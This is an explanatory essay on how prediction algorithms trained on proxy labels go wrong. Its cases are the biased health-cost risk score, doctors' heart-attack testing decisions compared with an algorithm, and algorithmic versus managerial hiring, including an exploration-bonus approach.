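An invented example shows why better forecasting would not help. Two patients each have four chronic conditions. One lives near a clinic and sees specialists regularly, so each condition costs $2,000 a year to treat. The other has no car and works irregular shifts, so they miss appointments, and each condition costs $1,500 a year to treat.

| Chronic conditions | Yearly bill with easy access to care | Yearly bill with poor access to care |
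|---|---|---|
| 3 | $6,000 | $4,500 |
| 4 | $8,000 | $6,000 |
| 5 | $10,000 | $7,500 |

Suppose the algorithm predicts every bill exactly and the hospital selects everyone above $7,000. The first patient gets a place and the second does not, although they are equally ill. A patient with poor access to care needs a fifth condition to qualify. If two patients both have a score of $6,000, the one with poor access has one more condition than the other. The study found a similar difference between Black and white patients with the same score. The patient who misses out may have more to gain from the program, because that patient lacks the extra appointments and nurse's help it provides.

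Giving the algorithm more information can make its rankings worse. Without data on car ownership, it might predict the average bill of $7,000 for both patients with four conditions and rank them equally. With that data, it predicts each bill correctly and ranks the second patient lower. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* recommends that developers leave out an input if, after accounting for the remaining inputs, it is related to the proxy in one direction and to the true outcome in the other. Car ownership should therefore be left out if people without cars tend to be sicker than their records suggest but have lower bills. This rule is hard to apply when developers cannot observe the true outcome, because they have to judge how the input relates to it from outside evidence.

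### Changing what the algorithm predicts

Obermeyer and colleagues first estimated the size of the problem by simulation. They replaced white patients above the threshold for automatic selection with sicker Black patients from below it, until Black and white patients near the threshold were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

That widely quoted figure measures the gap, not what a better algorithm would achieve. The swaps rely on the illnesses patients turned out to have, which an algorithm would have to predict, and they never bring in a sick white patient from below the threshold.

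A second exercise is closer to what a developer could do. The researchers trained three new algorithms on the same inputs, each with a different label: total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays) and the number of chronic conditions that flared up in the year. The table shows the results for the 3% of patients each algorithm ranked highest.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of those selected |
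|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Switching the algorithm's target from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the patients it selected. Those patients accounted for about 41% more of the illness and 27% less of the spending, so a hospital has to decide whether it wants to identify patients with high medical need or high costs.

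Saving money is a weak reason for using total cost as the label. The choice was understandable, because the programme exists partly to save money and the Society of Actuaries judged the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost. But the evidence on these programmes suggests that they work mainly by preventing emergencies, and that they raise spending on primary care and help at home. A manager who wants to save money should therefore care about avoidable costs. The algorithm trained to predict avoidable costs did better than the one trained on total cost on every measure in the table except total spending. Even the algorithm trained on illness captured almost as much avoidable cost as the one trained on total cost.

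The number of recorded illnesses is also a proxy for medical need. Doctors can record a condition only in patients they see, so people with poor access to care may have undiagnosed illnesses. If so, the count understates the need of Black patients, and the real gap is wider than the study found. The study also does not test whether the sickest patients benefit most from the programme, and some may be too ill for extra appointments to help much.

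### What the doctors did with the score

The hospital gave doctors details of each patient above the 55th percentile and asked them to consider enrolment, so they had a chance to correct the ranking. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme. If the hospital had enrolled the same proportion of patients at each score level but picked them at random within that level, the figure would have been 18.3%. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but by their own test the difference could easily be due to chance.

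The doctors did not pick out the sickest patients at each score level either. The patients who joined had 3.3% of all active chronic conditions in the sample, compared with 3.4% for a random draw at the same scores. Choosing the patients with the most predicted illness at each score would have raised that figure to 6.4% and the Black share of patients joining to 26.9%.

These numbers don't separate mistakes in medical judgement from decisions that served other goals. A doctor might pass over a very sick patient who already has good support, or favour one who is likely to keep appointments. Administrative rules, such as those about which practice a patient attended or whether the patient lived in a nursing home, also affected who joined. The results do show that asking doctors to review the scores did not undo the effect of the label.

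### The manufacturer's response

The researchers contacted the manufacturer after finishing their analysis. The company repeated it on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients, and found the same problem. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores.

The researchers and the company then tried a new label that combined predictions of health and cost, without changing the inputs or training process. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. Combining health and cost in one label requires someone to decide how much weight each gets. The original label also involved a value judgement of this kind, but no one had to state it. In 2019 the new version was still an experiment, and the researchers hoped the company would develop it for a future release.

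Later sources suggest that the problem was wider than one product. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021) draws on work with dozens of organisations and reports that biased algorithms influence care throughout the American health system. Those organisations had chosen to work with the researchers, so they may not be representative of the sector. *Against Predictive Optimization*, a critique of using predictions to make decisions about individuals, lists ImpactPro, made by the health-services company Optum, as a system that predicts health-care costs to help decide who is placed in a high-risk programme.

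Mullainathan (2021), one of the study's researchers, said in a presentation that the immediate cause was that the algorithm had optimised the objective it was given. He added, "But that's not our full objective". He called the choice of cost over health the deeper cause. Convenience probably explains part of this choice, as it did at CarCorp. Insurance claims already contain a dollar figure for every patient, while health has many dimensions and no single agreed measure.

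### Why the usual checks miss the fault

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) generalise from the case in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, whose title echoes Kerr's. They argue that algorithms trained on mismeasured proxies can reproduce racial bias and spread it on a larger scale, and that this kind of bias is harder to detect than others. They had already warned in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* (2017) that health records measure both inputs and outcomes imperfectly, so algorithms trained on them can magnify existing errors.

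Autor (2025), in *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions*, a lecture on the case, sets out the problem in symbols. Let $Y^*$ be a patient's real need and $\tilde{Y}$ the proxy, on the same scale. The proxy can be right on average over all patients, so that $E[\tilde{Y}] = E[Y^*]$, and still be wrong in opposite directions for the two groups:

$$E[\tilde{Y} - Y^* \mid \text{Black}] < 0 < E[\tilde{Y} - Y^* \mid \text{white}]$$

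Ordinary accuracy checks treat $\tilde{Y}$ as the truth, so repeating them separately for each race doesn't help. In the two-patient example, an auditor who compared predicted with actual bills would find no error for either patient.

Researchers still use such checks. *Prediction of non-emergent acute care utilization and cost among patients receiving Medicaid* (2024) compared predicted with observed costs by race and ethnicity for patients in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. This comparison is a sensible test of a cost forecast, but it would not show whether a score based on the forecast understated anyone's need.

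Other labels have the same weakness. Autor points out that supervisors' ratings can contain stereotypes. Some of these errors also reinforce themselves. People with poor credit scores pay higher interest, which can damage their credit further and so appear to confirm the score.

To detect a flawed proxy, researchers need a second measure of what they care about that does not share the proxy's flaw. Obermeyer and colleagues had diagnoses and blood tests as well as bills. When several candidate labels are available, a small sample may be enough to compare them. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care Datasets With Subgroup Learnability* (2025) describes a method tested on total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions, using the records of 1,024 patients, and reports that the method identified the least biased label.

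A different label can also reveal needs that doctors have missed. Some groups of patients report more knee pain than others whose X-rays doctors grade as equally severe. Slides on the website of the US National Academies describe an algorithm that researchers trained to predict patients' own pain scores from the X-rays alone. Its assessments accounted for much of the gap, so much of the extra pain had a visible cause in the knee that the standard grades did not capture. The grades had suggested that the cause lay outside the knee, and an algorithm trained to copy them would have repeated that judgement.

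### Testing for a forbidden target

Coston's test, mentioned earlier, checks whether an algorithm predicts an acceptable outcome better than one it should not be predicting. The analyst first uses cases set aside for this purpose to convert the algorithm's score into a separate probability for each outcome. This calibration is needed because a score designed to predict one outcome may contain a lot of information about another without being on the right scale for it. The analyst then calculates each person's loss on each outcome and checks whether the loss tends to be larger for the forbidden outcome.

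The test starts by assuming that the algorithm predicts the forbidden outcome at least as well as the acceptable ones, and the algorithm passes only if the data provide strong evidence against this assumption. A pass is therefore informative, but a failure may only mean that there were too few cases.

Coston applied the test to an algorithm that used admission test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether law students would earn above-median first-year grades. The acceptable outcomes were first-year grades, overall grades and passing the bar exam. The algorithm passed for gender, which was the worst predicted of the four outcomes for 45.7% of students and the best predicted for 2.4%. It failed for race, which was the best predicted for 91%. A version trained to conceal race also failed, although it would have appeared to pass without the calibration step.

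The 91% needs careful interpretation because 93% of the students in the data were white. An algorithm with no information about race could give every student a 93% chance of being white, and its loss for each white student would be 0.07. An algorithm with no information about grades would give every student a 50% chance of being above the median, for a loss of 0.69. Race would therefore seem better predicted than grades for most students even if the algorithm had no information about either, and calibration does not remove this advantage.

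The measure used for the mug-shot predictions, on which guessing scores 0.5, is better evidence because it does not depend on group size. The algorithm scored 0.89 for race but 0.63 for first-year grades, which it was trained to predict. Coston cautions against informal comparisons like this because they ignore sampling error, but chance is unlikely to explain so wide a gap. The concern about race is therefore justified, even though the test is inconclusive.

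Coston also examined COMPAS, a commercial score for predicting reoffending, with data from Broward County, Florida. The acceptable outcome was re-arrest within two years, and the forbidden ones were being under 25 and being Black. Coston does not object to using age as an input but wants to know whether the score does more than identify young people. The test result was not statistically significant for either age or race, although race came very close (p = 0.0255, against a required 0.025). The age result has the same weakness as the law-school result on race. Even in the highest-scoring tenth, only a third of people were under 25, and being a minority was enough to make their group easier to predict.

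Even a clear pass would not have resolved the main doubts about COMPAS. Re-arrest may be a poor measure of crime, and the data cover only defendants who were free to reoffend, while courts use such scores on all defendants. When an algorithm keeps failing despite plenty of data, Coston recommends reconsidering what it should predict before adjusting the model.

Testing the hospital's score for racial differences would probably have revealed little, because the average Black patient was at the 52nd percentile and the average white patient at the 50th. The score was unfair because Black patients were much sicker and should have ranked considerably higher. An analyst could use Coston's test to detect that fault by treating high spending as the forbidden outcome and serious illness as the acceptable one. But the analyst would need records of illness and would already have to suspect that spending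 was the wrong target.

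## Testing for heart attacks in emergency departments

Medical need has no single agreed measure, which is partly why hospitals used cost instead. An emergency doctor who suspects a heart attack has a more definite question to answer, which is whether an artery that supplies the heart is newly blocked. If it is, a cardiologist can usually reopen it with a stent, a small metal tube, and prompt treatment saves lives. But a blockage may cause only nausea, weakness or a mild squeezing in the chest, and acid reflux or a virus may cause the same symptoms.

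Doctors start with two cheap tests: an electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity, and a blood test for troponin, a sign of damaged heart muscle. Neither can confirm a blockage. The definitive test is catheterisation, in which a cardiologist passes an instrument into the arteries, injects dye and takes X-rays. Doctors can first try a stress test, which monitors the heart during exercise, but a patient who tests positive still needs catheterisation.

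*Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2019) compared doctors' decisions about whom to test with an algorithm's predictions of who had a blockage. It used records of 246,265 emergency visits by 129,859 patients to a large, top-ranked American hospital between January 2010 and May 2015. Doctors ordered a stress test or catheterisation after 2.9% of visits, and 14.6% of those tests led to a stent or bypass surgery.

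The researchers trained the algorithm to predict whether a tested patient received one of these treatments within ten days, as a proxy for a positive test. The proxy is reasonable because cardiologists also use catheterisation to place stents, and they should not catheterise a patient in an emergency unless they intend to treat what they find. The algorithm used 16,405 variables available when the patient arrived, including two years of diagnoses, laboratory results and vital signs, and the main symptom recorded at triage. It was trained on three quarters of the patients and evaluated on the rest.

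### Tests that rarely found a blockage

The researchers divided the tested patients into fifths by predicted risk. The last column of the table covers all patients at each level of predicted risk, tested or not.

| Predicted risk | Tests that led to treatment | Cost per life-year gained | Share of visits at which doctors tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 1.1% | $1,352,466 | 1.2% |
| Second fifth | 3.6% | $318,603 | 1.7% |
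| Third fifth | 7.0% | $192,482 | 4.7% |
| Fourth fifth | 16.8% | $114,146 | 8.8% |
| Highest fifth | 42.9% | $46,017 | 38.3% |

Mullainathan and Obermeyer count a test as worthwhile if it costs no more than $150,000 per life-year. By that standard, 62% of the tests were not worthwhile. The average test cost $89,714 per life-year, so the average alone would have made the hospital's testing look like good value. Across the range of clinical-trial estimates the researchers used for how much treatment helps, tests on patients in the three lowest fifths of predicted risk always cost more than $150,000 per life-year, and tests on patients in the top two fifths always cost less.

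Doctors' private information cannot justify these tests. If doctors had seen something alarming in patients whose records suggested low risk, the tests would have found more blockages. Selective labels are not a problem here either, because all of these patients were tested.

### High-risk patients whom nobody tested

Doctors did not test patients at about six in ten visits in the highest-risk group. Those patients have no test results, and their doctors may have had good reasons to think they were at lower risk than the algorithm predicted.

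Mullainathan and Obermeyer found strong evidence that doctors knew more than the algorithm. If the algorithm's predictions were right, testing the high-risk untested patients would reveal 2,738 blockages, about ten times as many as the doctors had found. The researchers considered this implausible. They then added ECG recordings for the patients who had them. Doctors had seen these recordings, but they were not among the main algorithm's inputs. Predicted risk fell for 97.5% of patients and for all of the highest-risk untested patients.

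So they checked the predictions against what happened to untested patients over the next 30 days. They counted deaths, dangerous heart rhythms (including cardiac arrest), and delayed diagnoses of heart damage confirmed by a troponin test. Widely used clinical rules recommend considering a test when the chance of such an event is above 2%. The rate was 1.1% among all eligible untested patients but 15.6% in the highest-risk tenth. The tenths were defined using the tested patients, so they differ in size among the untested. The 15.6% is imprecise because that group had only roughly 90 visits, or 0.15% of the untested. The next tenth was about five times larger and had a rate of 6.8%.

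If doctors had skipped the tests because of reassuring facts that the algorithm lacked, few of these patients should have come to harm. But a doctor could also recognise a blockage and not test for it because the patient was too frail for the treatment that would follow. Mullainathan and Obermeyer had already excluded people aged 80 or over and those with conditions such as dementia or advanced cancer. They also excluded untested patients with a recorded diagnosis of heart damage or a positive troponin test, assuming that their doctors had noticed the problem and chosen not to pursue it. The remaining untested patients in the high-risk group were 58.5 years old on average, close to the average of 57.8 for tested patients.

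Doctors may also have seen frailty that nobody recorded. To account for this, the researchers looked at ECGs, which doctors should order for anyone they suspect of having a blockage, even a patient too frail for a stent, because the result guides drug treatment and monitoring. In the highest-risk quarter, 19.1% of patients had neither a test for blockage nor an ECG. Of those patients, 4.3% had an adverse event, still more than twice the clinical threshold. The rate was 6.6% among untested patients without a troponin test. Both rates were below the 7.5% for all untested patients in that quarter, which suggests that frailty explains some of the missing tests but not most.

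The expense and risk of the tests are unlikely explanations too, because doctors at the same hospital were ordering them for patients who had almost no chance of benefiting. In the study's appendix, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) put the cost at nearly $30,000 for catheterisation, which can also cause a stroke, and around $4,000 for a stress test. A shortage of facilities did not seem to hold doctors back either, since the number of tests in the preceding hours did not affect a new patient's chance of being tested.

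The adverse events compared with the 2% threshold include deaths from any cause, and people at high risk of a blockage may also be more likely to die of other things. The event rates therefore don't measure how many of these patients a test would have saved.

### Comparing shifts

A trial would test some high-risk patients at random and see whether they lived longer. Mullainathan and Obermeyer approximated such a trial using patients' arrival times. A team of mostly nurses assesses each patient at a triage desk, and what the team notices can influence what the doctor does later. One nurse might tell the doctor that a patient with chest pain is sweating, while another might attribute the sweat to hot weather. As a result, doctors test more often on some shifts than on others. Patients are assigned to shifts quasi-randomly once researchers account for the time of day, the weekday and the season.

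For each patient, the researchers calculated how often doctors tested everyone else on the same shift. They then related this rate to what happened to the patient over the following year. On average, patients who arrived on high-testing shifts did no better. But the effect varied with predicted risk, $m$. When all the rates are written as fractions, the estimated change in one-year deaths for a given rise in the shift's testing rate was proportional to

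$$0.04 - 0.43\,m$$

This is negative only when $m$ is above about 9%, so extra testing was associated with fewer deaths only among patients above roughly that risk. In the highest-risk fifth, patients on the highest-testing shifts had a one-year death rate about 2.5 percentage points, or about a third, lower than those on the lowest-testing shifts.

The benefit could be much smaller, because the estimate of 0.43 has a standard error of 0.20. The estimated benefit also looks large for the amount of extra testing. By one of the researchers' estimates, doctors tested 5.8% of the highest-risk patients on low-testing shifts and 32.3% on high-testing shifts. If the difference in deaths applies to the same shifts, doctors prevented about one death for every eleven extra tests.

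Part of the benefit may come from other things that attentive triage teams do. Mullainathan and Obermeyer reply that better care in general would have helped low-risk patients too, but a team alert to heart trouble might also get patients an ECG and blood-thinning drugs sooner, which would help the same high-risk patients who gain from testing. Patients were similar across shifts in age, sex, race and income, so a difference in who arrived is a less likely explanation.

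To estimate how many useful tests doctors were missing, the researchers imagined that all patients in the highest-risk fifth had arrived on high-testing shifts. This would have increased the number of tests by 15.6%. When they included every risk group in which testing appeared cost-effective, the increase was 99.5%. Using the 15.6% estimate, cutting the low-value tests and adding the missing ones would reduce total testing by 47% and lower the average cost per life-year to $59,390.

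The researchers repeated the main comparison with 4.4 million visits by patients in Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people. They classified 52.6% of tests as over-testing and estimated that the number of missing tests equalled at least 17.9% of the number performed. The Medicare data contain no ECGs or laboratory results, so they are weaker evidence that the untested patients were suitable for treatment.

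### Could doctors simply value tests differently?

A simplified version of the researchers' model, with a test that never errs, shows why it matters that both kinds of error occur. Let $b$ be the chance of a blockage, $c$ the cost of the test including its health risks, and $g$ the net gain from treating a blockage. Let $\nu$ be anything extra that the doctor gets from ordering the test, such as a fee. The doctor should test when

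$$b > \frac{c-\nu}{g}$$

If $c$ is 5 and $g$ is 50, the threshold is 10% for a doctor who gets nothing extra for testing. A doctor who gets a fee worth 3 has a threshold of 4%, and so tests too many people but would never pass over somebody with a 30% risk. If a doctor dislikes testing and $\nu$ is −3, the threshold rises to 16%. This doctor passes over some people who should be tested but would never test somebody with a 2% risk. No single value of $\nu$ can lead a doctor who estimates $b$ correctly to make both errors. Rambachan's test of the New York judges relies on the same logic.

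The formula describes one doctor, but the main results pool all the doctors at the hospital. If some doctors were eager to test and others reluctant, the pooled results could include both errors even if every doctor judged risk correctly. But the reluctant doctors would then drop the least useful tests first, and this doesn't appear in the shift data. The lowest-testing shifts tested 87% fewer of the lowest-risk patients than the highest-testing shifts did, and 82% fewer of the highest-risk patients. Medicare hospitals with low testing rates showed the same pattern. Paying doctors less for tests would therefore probably reduce useful tests as well as wasteful ones.

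Some more complicated goals could still explain the over-testing. The philosophers Grote and Buchholz note that the study takes a public-health perspective, although it analyses individual doctors' decisions. A doctor who feels responsible to the patient rather than the health budget may ignore the price of a test. The cost calculation also gives no value to reassurance, which many patients with chest pain would value. In the lecture slides *Where machine learning fits into health and economics*, Obermeyer states the assumption that knowing a patient is not having a heart attack has no intrinsic value.

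Doctors may also care more about missing a deadly illness than about ordering a wasted test. In *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?*, published by You Can Know Things, an emergency doctor writes that the main aim of a first assessment is to find out whether the patient has "a condition that could kill you", even a rare one. A doctor with this aim would order many tests that find nothing. So would a doctor who fears being sued, and missed heart attacks are still the top malpractice claim, according to Obermeyer's *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning* (2023).

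These concerns would lower the testing threshold for everyone unless they are stronger for some patients than for others. They may well be, because failing to test a patient with chest pain is harder to defend in court than failing to test one with nausea. A doctor who understood the risks perfectly but feared blame might over-test people with chest pain and pay less attention to the others. The data fit this account to some extent, since patients with chest pain were 16 percentage points more likely to be tested than other patients at the same predicted risk. Mullainathan and Obermeyer suggest instead that doctors give too much weight to the stereotypical symptom, but the testing data alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

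The failure to order ECGs for high-risk patients looks much more like a prediction mistake than the low-value tests do, since many of those tests could reflect goals that the cost calculation omits. An ECG is cheap and harmless, and a doctor who feared blame would have good reason to order one for a patient known to be at risk. It's hard to think of a goal that would lead a doctor to recognise a possible heart attack and not order an ECG.

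The information that doctors neglected also suggests that they were making a mistake. Of the simpler linear models that the researchers fitted, the best predictor of blockages used 224 variables, while the best predictor of doctors' testing decisions used only 49. The additional information in the larger model helped predict who had a blockage but had no detectable effect on whom doctors tested. In particular, doctors gave too little weight to past laboratory results and vital signs, which are long series of numbers that are hard to take in at a glance. More experienced doctors matched their tests to risk more closely, perhaps because they had learned from their mistakes, though they may also differ from other doctors in other ways.

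### When the record depends on who seeks care

Mullainathan and Obermeyer used strokes to illustrate their 2017 warning about health records. A stroke enters the records only if the patient seeks care and a doctor suspects a stroke and orders the right tests. When they trained a model to predict strokes among emergency patients, its strongest predictors included an earlier stroke and a history of cardiovascular disease, as expected, but also accidental injury, an abnormal breast finding, colon cancer screening and sinusitis.

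Sinusitis and cancer screening are unlikely to cause strokes. They are more common in the records of people who see doctors often, and doctors have more chances to find a stroke in those people. An algorithm trained on this label therefore partly predicts who uses health care, as the one trained on costs did.

Discover Magazine's *How bias can creep into health care algorithms and data* explains that "silent" heart attacks, which people have without realising it, can go unrecorded in the same way. The heart-attack study reduced this problem by confirming diagnoses with troponin results and finding deaths through Social Security records. But it could detect other adverse events only when patients returned to the same health system, so the true rates among untested patients may be higher.

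The inputs can also reflect doctors' earlier decisions. *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* trained models only on the charges from a patient's first day in hospital, which record what the staff had ordered. The models scored 0.89 for predicting death in hospital (guessing scores 0.5), close to models that used full medical records. An algorithm can therefore seem to add insight when it is repeating what doctors already suspect. Mullainathan and Obermeyer guarded against this by leaving out everything that staff ordered or recorded after triage.

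In *Disparate Treatment and Outcomes in Emergency Departments*, Philip and Ozkaya (2024) used a similar design to study strokes in Florida. They used later evidence to identify strokes that doctors had missed at first. Doctors were about twice as likely to miss a stroke in a Black patient, mostly because they tested Black patients less often.

### Trials in hospitals

None of this shows that patients would do better if doctors saw an algorithm's predictions. Researchers in the RAPIDxAI trial randomly assigned twelve Australian emergency departments to use a different tool or continue with usual care. The tool estimated whether a patient with raised troponin had a type 1 heart attack, the kind caused by a blocked artery, or another heart injury, and it recommended treatment. According to the American College of Cardiology's *Re-engineering the Clinical Approach to Suspected Cardiac Chest Pain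 Assessment* (2024), 26.0% of patients in departments with the tool died of heart disease, had a heart attack or made an unplanned return to hospital for heart trouble within six months. The figure for usual care was 26.4%, so the tool made no detectable difference.

The tool changed what doctors ordered. Among patients whose condition was not classed as a type 1 heart attack, 5.2% had an invasive examination of their arteries with the tool, compared with 9.4% without it. Deaths and heart attacks within 30 days were no more common with the tool, which suggests that doctors can safely do without some of these examinations. Medicom's *RAPIDxAI can AI augmented chest pain assessment improve cardiovascular outcomes* also reports an exploratory analysis that excluded 165 patients with an obvious type of heart attack and found a 19% lower rate of cardiovascular death or heart attack with the tool.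 That result only just reached statistical significance, so a new trial is needed to confirm it.

In its main comparison, RAPIDxAI tested whether an algorithm can improve decisions about patients who already had a raised troponin result and a doctor who suspected a heart problem. It therefore could not test whether an alert would help patients whom nobody suspects of having one, the group Mullainathan and Obermeyer worry about most.

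Another randomised trial, by Upton and colleagues, gave doctors AI help in choosing which patients with suspected heart disease should have an invasive examination. 2 Minute Medicine's *Artificial intelligence augmented decision making failed to show non inferiority* reports that the trial did not show that decisions with AI were at least as good as doctors' decisions alone, within a margin set in advance. This result doesn't show that the AI made decisions worse.

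Better information may also fail to change care for reasons unrelated to anyone's judgement of risk. The PRESC1SE-MI trial, which did not involve AI, compared taking two blood samples for troponin tests one hour apart with taking them three hours apart, across 67,624 visits to 20 hospitals in 11 countries. The shorter interval was as safe as the longer one, but patients did not leave the emergency department any sooner, according to a 2026 report in CLP, a trade magazine for clinical laboratories.

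## Hiring: job tests, résumé screening and managers' judgement

An employer may want several things from a new worker, so it has no single test of whether it hired the right person, whereas an emergency department can usually find out eventually whether a patient had a blocked artery. The worker should be productive and stay long enough to repay the cost of training, and may also have to get on with a team. The firm may also want staff from varied backgrounds, and may want to learn whether applicants of a kind it has rarely hired, such as those from an unfamiliar university, tend to do well.

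Personnel records cover these goals unevenly. Almost every firm records when each worker started and left. Some firms count output, mostly in jobs where people work alone on one repeated task. If firms record team fit at all, it is usually as an interviewer's score. What a firm learns by trying an unfamiliar applicant doesn't appear in anyone's record, because it helps with later hiring decisions. Hiring algorithms therefore tend to predict how long people will stay or whether they will pass the firm's own interviews.

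### A job test and the managers who overrule it

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms recruiting for the same kind of low-skilled service job. They could not name the job but compare it to data entry, marking standardised tests and call-centre work. The firms paid for weeks of training, yet half of the workers who had left did so within about 99 days. Length of stay therefore mattered a great deal to the firms, and the researchers used it as their main measure of a good hire.

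An outside company sold the firms an online test of technical skills, personality, cognitive ability and responses to job scenarios. Its algorithm gave each applicant a colour, based on the answers that had best predicted earlier workers' performance. About 48% of applicants were green (the best rating), 32% yellow and 20% red. The firms encouraged managers to consider the colour but let them hire whomever they preferred.

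The firms introduced the test at different times in different locations, so the researchers could separate its effect from general trends. Workers stayed about 25% longer after a location adopted the test. Firms that expected little from such a test may not have bought it, so the gain could be smaller at other firms.

Managers often hired a yellow applicant while a green one was available. Hoffman and colleagues call this an exception. For each pool of applicants, they counted every pair in which the manager hired the lower-rated person and left the higher-rated one unhired, then divided by the largest number of such pairs the manager could have produced:

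$$\text{exception rate} = \frac{Y_h G_u + R_h\,(G_u + Y_u)}{\text{largest possible number}}$$

Here $G$, $Y$ and $R$ are the numbers of green, yellow and red applicants, and the subscripts stand for hired and unhired. Suppose a pool has five greens, three yellows and two reds, and the manager hires two greens and a yellow. The yellow was hired over the three remaining greens, so there are three exceptions. The maximum for three hires is 19, which would come from hiring both reds and a yellow, so the exception rate is 3/19, or 16%. The average rate across real pools was 22%.

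Some managers made far more exceptions than others, and their hires left sooner. Among managers at the same location with similar applicant pools, those with an exception rate one standard deviation higher (about 10 percentage points) had hires who stayed about 6% less time. Locations with many exceptions also gained less from the test. The gain was about 25% at a location with an average exception rate and about 9% at a location with a rate one standard deviation above average.

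### From shorter stays to poor judgement

Workers hired by the managers who overruled the job test most often left sooner than other managers' hires. A manager who wants exactly what the firm wants would overrule the test only after noticing something it missed. Each exception should then replace a worker with a better one, and the managers who make the most exceptions should be those with the best private information, so their hires should stay longer. Because they left sooner, private information cannot be the whole explanation for the exceptions.

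In the researchers' model, a manager values an applicant at

$$(1-k)\,a + k\,b$$

where $a$ is the applicant's worth to the firm, $b$ is anything else that sways the manager, and $k$ is the weight on it. A larger $k$ leads to more exceptions and worse hires. But $b$ covers both a manager who favours people with the same hobbies and one who is overconfident about reading character in an interview. The first is pursuing a private goal and the second is making a prediction mistake. The data on stays can't separate them. A firm may want to restrict both managers, but feedback about past hires would help only the one who is mistaken.

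The data also don't include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would appear to have made an exception. The results held when Hoffman and colleagues looked only at pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this should be less common.

They also compared people hired as exceptions with higher-rated people from the same pool whom the firm hired in a later month. Passed-over greens stayed about 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, though this difference could be due to chance. Compared with the reds hired ahead of them, passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer and passed-over yellows about 12% longer. This is useful evidence against the managers' judgement, but it leaves out applicants who were never hired, who may have had weaknesses that the managers noticed.

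### Were the managers choosing faster workers?

A manager might knowingly hire someone likely to leave early because that person will work faster. Hoffman and colleagues could check this at six of the firms, which recorded output per hour for 62,427 workers, about a quarter of all hires. Workers completed 8.4 tasks an hour on average. Managers with an exception rate one standard deviation higher hired people who completed 0.11 fewer tasks an hour, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

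The top of the 95% confidence range is a gain of about 0.08 tasks an hour, or 1%. Even that gain in speed wouldn't justify the exceptions, because workers who produced 1% more per hour but stayed 6% less time would each produce less in total, before counting the cost of training a replacement.

The output records don't measure workers' accuracy, reliability or politeness to customers, and they cover only people who finished training. But personal fit, another goal an employer might have, mattered little here because these workers did not work in teams and the managers who hired them generally did not supervise them afterwards. The result resembles the finding that most judges who overrode risk scores did worse than the algorithm. Hoffman and colleagues caution that managers' private information may be more valuable in skilled jobs with complex tasks.

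### Giving a bonus for uncertainty

If a firm has interviewed few people with a certain background, an algorithm that selects applicants who resemble past successful hires can give little more than a guess at their chances, and better data on current staff will not fix this. If the guess is low, the algorithm rejects them, and the firm never finds out whether the guess was right.

Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, treat hiring as a bandit problem. In a bandit problem, a gambler facing several slot machines with unknown payouts must choose between playing the best one so far (exploitation) and trying others to learn about them (exploration). Standard supervised learning only exploits.

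Li and colleagues used 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company for jobs in areas such as consulting, financial analysis and data science. Recruiters rejected 95% of applicants on their résumés, and only about 10% of interviews led to a hire. The researchers labelled each interviewed applicant by whether the person received and accepted an offer. Many commercial tools predict whether a recruiter would grant an interview, or count everyone without an interview as a failure. Li and colleagues avoided both methods because they assume the recruiter's decision was right.

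They compared two algorithms that began with the same predictions, trained on interviews from 2016 and 2017. The supervised algorithm chose the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired, $\hat{p}(x)$. The exploring one chose those with the highest

$$s(x) = \hat{p}(x) + \alpha\sqrt{(x-\bar{x})'\,V^{-1}\,(x-\bar{x})}$$

Here $x$ is the list of an applicant's characteristics, $\bar{x}$ is the average list, and $V$ measures how much those characteristics have varied among the people in the training data. The square root is the exploration bonus, which is large for someone whose characteristics are rare in the data. Li and colleagues set $\alpha$ at 1.96, so the score is roughly the top of a 95% range for the applicant's true chance.

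An invented example with one characteristic shows how the bonus shrinks. A firm has interviewed 1,000 people, 40 of whom had an unusual degree. It predicts a 25% chance for an applicant with an ordinary degree and a 15% chance for one with the unusual degree.

| Past interviews | Score with an ordinary degree | Score with the unusual degree |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000, of which 40 with the unusual degree | 0.25 + 0.01 = 0.26 | 0.15 + 0.30 = 0.45 |
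| 1,500, of which 300 with the unusual degree | 0.25 + 0.03 = 0.28 | 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25 |

At first, the algorithm selects people with the unusual degree for interviews. If they keep doing no better than predicted, it stops favouring them once it has enough data. If they do better, the prediction rises and they no longer need the bonus to be selected.

Li and colleagues ran both algorithms on applications from January 2018 to April 2019, updating them after every 100 applicants.

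| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share | Share of women | Estimated share hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Supervised algorithm | 4.2% | 41% | 32% |
| Exploring algorithm | 24.3% | 38% | 27% |

Both algorithms were much better than the recruiters at finding people the firm would hire, but the supervised one more than halved the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees. The exploring algorithm chose a more racially diverse group than the recruiters did and still found more successful candidates. A wish for racial diversity therefore can't explain the recruiters' low success rate.

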